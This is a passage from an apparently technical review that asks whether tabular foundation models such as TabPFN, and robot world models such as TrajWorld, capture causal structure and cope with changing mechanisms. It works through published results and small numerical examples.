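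The best explanation for the current successes is that models use prior knowledge to identify similar genes and predict similar effects for them. None of these tests shows that a model has learned causal structure, and high accuracy on randomly chosen unseen genes would not show it either, because many of them have close relatives in the training data. A stricter test would hold out whole protein complexes or pathways at once. Predictions based on similar genes should then move towards the average, while a model that had learned how genes act on each other might still predict well. *TxPert*, which also builds on known biochemical relationships, takes a step towards such a test by reporting accuracy separately for well-studied and little-studied areas of biology. Training on knockdown and testing on activation would also be a good test if it covered hundreds of genes, because a causal model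 should predict which effects reverse.

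## Does training on many causal structures prepare a model for new ones?

Most of the methods so far learn how causes work from data about a single problem, such as one hospital's patients or one country's electricity demand. Another approach is to train one model in advance on millions of small tables, each with its own causal structure, and then give it the data for a new problem. The best known of these models, called tabular foundation models, is TabPFN. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain its second version for statisticians in *TabPFN*. TabPFN's developers have since released several more versions, most recently *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

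### How TabPFN learns to predict

The training uses only artificial tables and works as follows:

1. Draw a random structural causal model. The graph, the equations and the noise all vary, and the equations can be small neural networks or decision trees.
2. Generate a table from it by drawing the noise and computing each variable from its causes. Pick one variable as the outcome and some of the others as inputs, and leave the rest out of the table.
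3. Hide the outcomes in some of the rows.
4. Give the table to a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the hidden outcomes.
5. Repeat with a new causal model. The second version of TabPFN trained on about 130 million tables.

Because the variables are chosen at random, the inputs can be causes of the outcome, effects of it or neither, and some causes are usually missing. The network does not change after training. The user gives it new rows along with labelled rows, which are past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the new outcomes immediately. This is called in-context learning. Zhang and colleagues report that TabPFN's developers found it did significantly better than random forests and boosted trees on more than 50 datasets.

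### Averaging over causal structures

In theory, the best prediction under this training is an average over all the causal models that could have produced the labelled rows. With D for the labelled rows and s for a causal model, it is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_s p(y | x, s) · p(s | D)

Suppose the training tables came from only two causal models, half from each. In the first, Y = X + noise. In the second, X has no effect and Y is just noise. The noise is normal with variance 1. A user supplies two labelled rows, one with x = 1 and y = 1, the other with x = 2 and y = 1. These rows are 1.65 times as likely under the first model, so about 62% of the training tables with rows like these came from it. For a new case with x = 3, the best prediction is 0.62 × 3, or about 1.9. With more rows, the first model's share would approach 0% or 100%.

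The network never has to work out which variable causes which, because the hidden outcomes in each training table come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Consider two more causal models:

- X has variance 1, and Y = X + noise of variance 1.
- Y has variance 2, and X = Y/2 + noise of variance 0.5.

If everything is normally distributed with mean zero, both models give the same distribution of X and Y, and in both the best prediction of Y when X = x is x. If something then raises every X by 4, Y also rises by 4 in the first model, so the prediction is still right. In the second, X does not cause Y, so Y stays the same and the prediction is 4 too high. Because the original distributions are identical, TabPFN has no basis for predicting differently in the two cases. *Use What You Know* (2026) notes that existing training sets for tabular foundation models do not directly support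 simulated interventions.

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes models that do train on interventions. The network is given ordinary data and learns to predict what would happen if someone set a treatment to a chosen value. This makes the causal direction matter, but it can't supply information that the data lack. If the two models above were equally common in training, the best prediction for raising X by 4 would be that Y rises by 2, which is wrong in both. More rows would not change that prediction. Designers can avoid the problem by training only on tables that satisfy certain assumptions, such as no hidden confounders, but Stith and colleagues note that a user can't test this assumption in practice.

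### What the labelled rows have to contain

If a cause is no longer measured at deployment, the user can delete its column from the labelled rows and run TabPFN again. This has the same strengths and weaknesses as refitting a model without that cause, but takes only seconds.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, found that TabPFN was especially vulnerable to losing columns. However, their framework keeps the lost column in the labelled rows and fills in values for it at deployment. As with mean imputation, the model treats the invented values as real. The result is a warning against using TabPFN this way, but it is weaker evidence of how TabPFN would perform if the user deleted the column from both the labelled rows and the deployment data.

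A newly measured cause helps only if some labelled rows include it. Cheng and colleagues simply discard new columns, because without labelled rows or further assumptions the old data do not determine the new cause's effect. Pretraining can still reduce the number of labelled rows needed. Zhu, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Tabular Few-Shot Generalization Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces*, designed a method called FLAT for cases with very few. It describes each column j by

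p_j = g( average of f(x_ij, y_i) over the labelled rows i )

where f and g are neural networks trained on many other datasets. A second network then combines the columns according to these descriptions. FLAT can therefore handle any number of columns in any order, and unlike the language-model method LBC, it doesn't need their names. But since the description depends on the outcomes y_i, FLAT can't describe a column that appears only in unlabelled rows.

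Zhu and colleagues used 118 public datasets, training on some and testing on others with 1 to 15 labelled rows. The task is hard with so few rows; on the medical datasets, logistic regression was right 64% of the time with five and 73% with fifteen. They report that FLAT did considerably better than existing methods, including the first version of TabPFN.

When a mechanism changes, a model adjusts only to the extent that its labelled rows reflect the change. Suppose X2 stops acting in the three-cause example, and 100 of 1,000 labelled rows date from after the change. A model that treats all rows alike will learn a coefficient of 1.8 on X2, since nine tenths of the rows still show an effect of 2. Its error after the change is 16.5, compared with 18 for the old predictor and 10 for the best possible one. If half the rows are new, the coefficient is 1 and the error is 12. A shift in a hidden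 cause has a similar result. If the mean of X3 rises from 2 to 4, the correct intercept rises from 6 to 12, but a model trained on the original mix, with one tenth of the rows new, learns 6.6.

*CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) simulated such changes with streams of data from causal models whose equations change. After a change, the tested classifiers' accuracy tended to drop and then gradually recover. Choosing labelled rows that resemble the new case does not solve the problem. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on industrial data collected over time, this often selects rows that are out of date.

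Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose an alarm for failures at deployment. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its predictions on a new batch of cases while still predicting a set of labelled training cases correctly. If the network can easily do both, the new batch probably differs from the training data.

The alarm needs no outcomes from the new batch, which makes it practical but also limits what it can detect. Under the paper's theorem, with a significance level of 5% and 99 calibration rounds, a batch with the usual distribution of inputs sets off the alarm at most 6% of the time. This bound is meant to limit false alarms, but it also applies when X2 no longer affects the outcome and still varies as before, so the alarm would almost always miss that change.

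### Training on mechanisms that drift

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, changed the artificial tables so that the labelled rows and the hidden outcomes no longer come from the same distribution. For each table, they do the following:

1. Draw a structural causal model as before, and select a few of its links from cause to effect.
2. Draw a second causal model that takes the time as input and gives the strength of the selected links as output.
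3. Generate rows for a series of periods while the links change.
4. Give the network labelled rows from the earlier periods, each with its time, and train it to predict outcomes in later ones.

Only a few links change, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis proposes. Because the second model is itself causal, several links can change together, as they might after a new policy. The network trained on about 31 million such tables.

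Helli and colleagues tested the new model on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets, always predicting later periods from earlier ones. The baselines included boosted trees and the ordinary TabPFN, with and without time as an input. The table compares the new model with the best baseline for each measure. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Measure in later periods | Synthetic, best baseline | Synthetic, new model | Real, best baseline | Real, new model |
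|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains on synthetic data are large, but those datasets have stronger shifts, and some change smoothly over time, much like the training tables. In one, groups of points move steadily across a plane. Given data from periods 0 to 3, the new model correctly moved the boundary between the groups in periods 4 to 6, while the ordinary TabPFN barely moved it. On real data, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but the improvement in AUC was well within the margin of error. Within the training periods, the new model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

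The better calibration on real data may be the more useful result, because training on changing mechanisms can make a model's predictions about the future less confident. Suppose the coefficient on X2 has always been 2, and in a quarter of the training tables with this history it then drops to zero. The best prediction uses a coefficient of 1.5. In the three-cause example, this gives an error of 10.5 if X2 keeps acting and 14.5 if it stops, compared with 10 and 18 for the old formula. The model can't predict the change, but it can hedge against it, as long as the training tables contain such changes about as often as the real world does.

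Later evidence is less favourable. Nguyen and colleagues tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift and report an average change of −1.4 points on the shifted data. On the datasets where the shift was harmful, the average change was −2.2 points, and the shift remained harmful on all of them. Three of the datasets on which the model made results worse, PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, come from images, and shifts such as a new background or drawing style are very different from the gradual drift the model trained on. The comparison therefore suggests that training on one kind of change gives little protection against others, without refuting the original results.

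The ordinary models may also cope with time better than with new places. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares tabular foundation models with tuned conventional ones on 142 datasets. The foundation models did worse at predicting later periods, mostly because 57% of the datasets testing this had more than 100,000 training rows, which these models handle badly. After allowing for size, they were no longer at a significant disadvantage in predicting later periods, but they still were in predicting for unseen groups, such as a new hospital or country. Part of that remaining gap may come from how the benchmark prepared the data, since one version of TabPFN did substantially better on grouped data without that preparation.

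### Are causal training data what matters?

Training on artificial causal models does not seem essential for making predictions on new tables. In *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on one real table each. At every step, they picked a random column as the outcome and some of the others as inputs, then hid the outcome in part of the rows. One network trained only on images of handwritten digits, with a column for each pixel, yet it learned to predict Californian house prices from labelled examples. Another, trained on a table of American colleges, came close to a random forest across 107 unrelated datasets.

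They repeated this with 88 training tables. Tables that worked well for one type of problem usually worked well for others. Using a training table from the same field as the test did not help. The number of columns mattered far more than the number of rows. The colleges table, with 7,063 rows and 45 columns, gave an average AUC of 0.916 on classification. A table of poker hands with a million rows but only 11 columns gave 0.706, and a chess table with 7 columns gave 0.686.

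The likely reason is that a table with more columns can provide more prediction tasks. There are fewer than 450 ways to choose an outcome and a set of inputs from 7 columns, but about 800 trillion from 45. When Ma and colleagues limited the number of tasks without changing the table, networks trained on five tasks did little better than guessing, while those trained on tens of thousands did well.

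Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that the Bayesian explanation can't account for these results. A table of colleges doesn't supply a range of causal models that includes one for house prices. They propose that the network learns a general procedure for finding the labelled rows most relevant to a new case and combining their outcomes. In their experiments, networks that were better at finding relevant rows also predicted better, and forcing a network to work more like a nearest-neighbour method made only a limited difference.

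The two explanations are partly compatible, since the Bayesian one describes the best answer for a given collection of training tables and the other describes how a network might compute an answer. But if Shaheen and colleagues are right, these models depend heavily on their labelled rows. A network that combines past outcomes has no obvious way to predict what happens after a cause stops acting if all its labelled rows come from before that change.

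Other models are also trained on data that is not purely causal. *Mitra* (2025) adds tables generated from decision trees, and *FTFM* (2026) uses equal shares of artificial causal tables and real tables in the later stages of training. *TabICLv2* (2026) notes in its review of the field that training on many real tables can be competitive. Variety seems to matter more than where the tables come from. When *Shaping the Prior* (2026) compared different ingredients of artificial tables, the diversity of mechanisms helped most, and simulated shifts helped further.

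Causal training data may matter more when the task itself is causal. *TabCausal* (2026) trains a network to recover the causal graph from a table. Training on a wider range of graphs and mechanisms raised its F1 score from 0.659 to 0.882, with the same network and training budget. Even the ordinary TabPFN contains some causal information, which *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) extracted as causal graphs, mainly from the middle layers. But the network can contain this information without using it to adjust when a mechanism changes.

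The single-table studies compared models on ordinary benchmarks, so they show that causal training data are unnecessary for predicting more cases of the same kind. They do not show whether such data help when the causes change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is more relevant to that question because Helli and colleagues attribute most of its gains to the changing mechanisms in its training tables.

### Machines with different sensors

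Robots provide another test because each has its own sensors and motors. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, trained a model called TrajWorld on data from 80 simulated environments. It predicts a machine's next sensor readings from its recent ones and the commands sent to its motors. Each environment had between 3 and 78 state variables and between 1 and 21 motor commands.

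Earlier models often padded every list of readings with zeros to the same length, so the fifth number might be a joint angle in one machine and a speed in another. TrajWorld treats each number as a separate item. A machine with five sensors and two motors provides eight items at each time step, including the reward, which scores how well it is doing its task. The model sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins, then alternates between comparing each variable with its own past and comparing the variables with each other at one time step. Its input doesn't identify the machine, so it has to infer which one it is from up to 20 recent steps.

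In two smaller experiments, Yin and colleagues changed the physics of one system at a time. In one, they trained a model on pendulums with gravity between 8 and 12 m/s² and tested it on pendulums with gravity between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s². In the other, they changed properties such as mass and friction in Walker2D, a two-legged walker. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for the models without further training.

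| Machine | Repeat the last reading | TrajWorld without history | TrajWorld with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.3 | 0.017 | 0.0029 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 2.1 | 0.72 |

Gravity is a hidden cause here that stays constant within each environment. The recent steps show how fast the pendulum falls, and using them reduced the error by a factor of about six. This works because the result of each action is visible a moment later, so the history keeps supplying labelled examples.

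The full model also had to predict the motion of carts balancing two or three poles, which were not in its training data. Given ten steps of history, it correctly predicted how the cart would move when pushed left or right, although Yin and colleagues show this only for a few example runs.

The main test held out three machines from a standard collection (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D). TrajWorld was then trained on 15 datasets from these machines, with and without pretraining on the 80 environments. Pretraining reduced the average prediction error on 12 of the 15 datasets. The same pretraining made predictions worse for a conventional network with padded inputs, so whether a model benefits from training on other machines depends on how it represents its variables.

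Better predictions did not always lead to better decisions. Yin and colleagues used the models to rank control programs by how well they would perform, then compared their rankings with the true ones. Pretraining improved TrajWorld's rankings on average. The correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.49 to 0.94 for one HalfCheetah dataset, but fell from 0.81 to 0.31 for one Hopper dataset.

The excluded machines also resembled some in the training data, which contained other versions of the cheetah, hopper and walker with different sensors or numbers of limbs. Pretraining still helped after Yin and colleagues removed two of the six data sources, but the remaining sources included some of these versions. As with unseen genes, a stricter test would exclude all related machines. TrajWorld also can't predict a value outside the range of its bins, so it would fail if a change pushed a reading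 beyond that range, even if the recent history made the change obvious.
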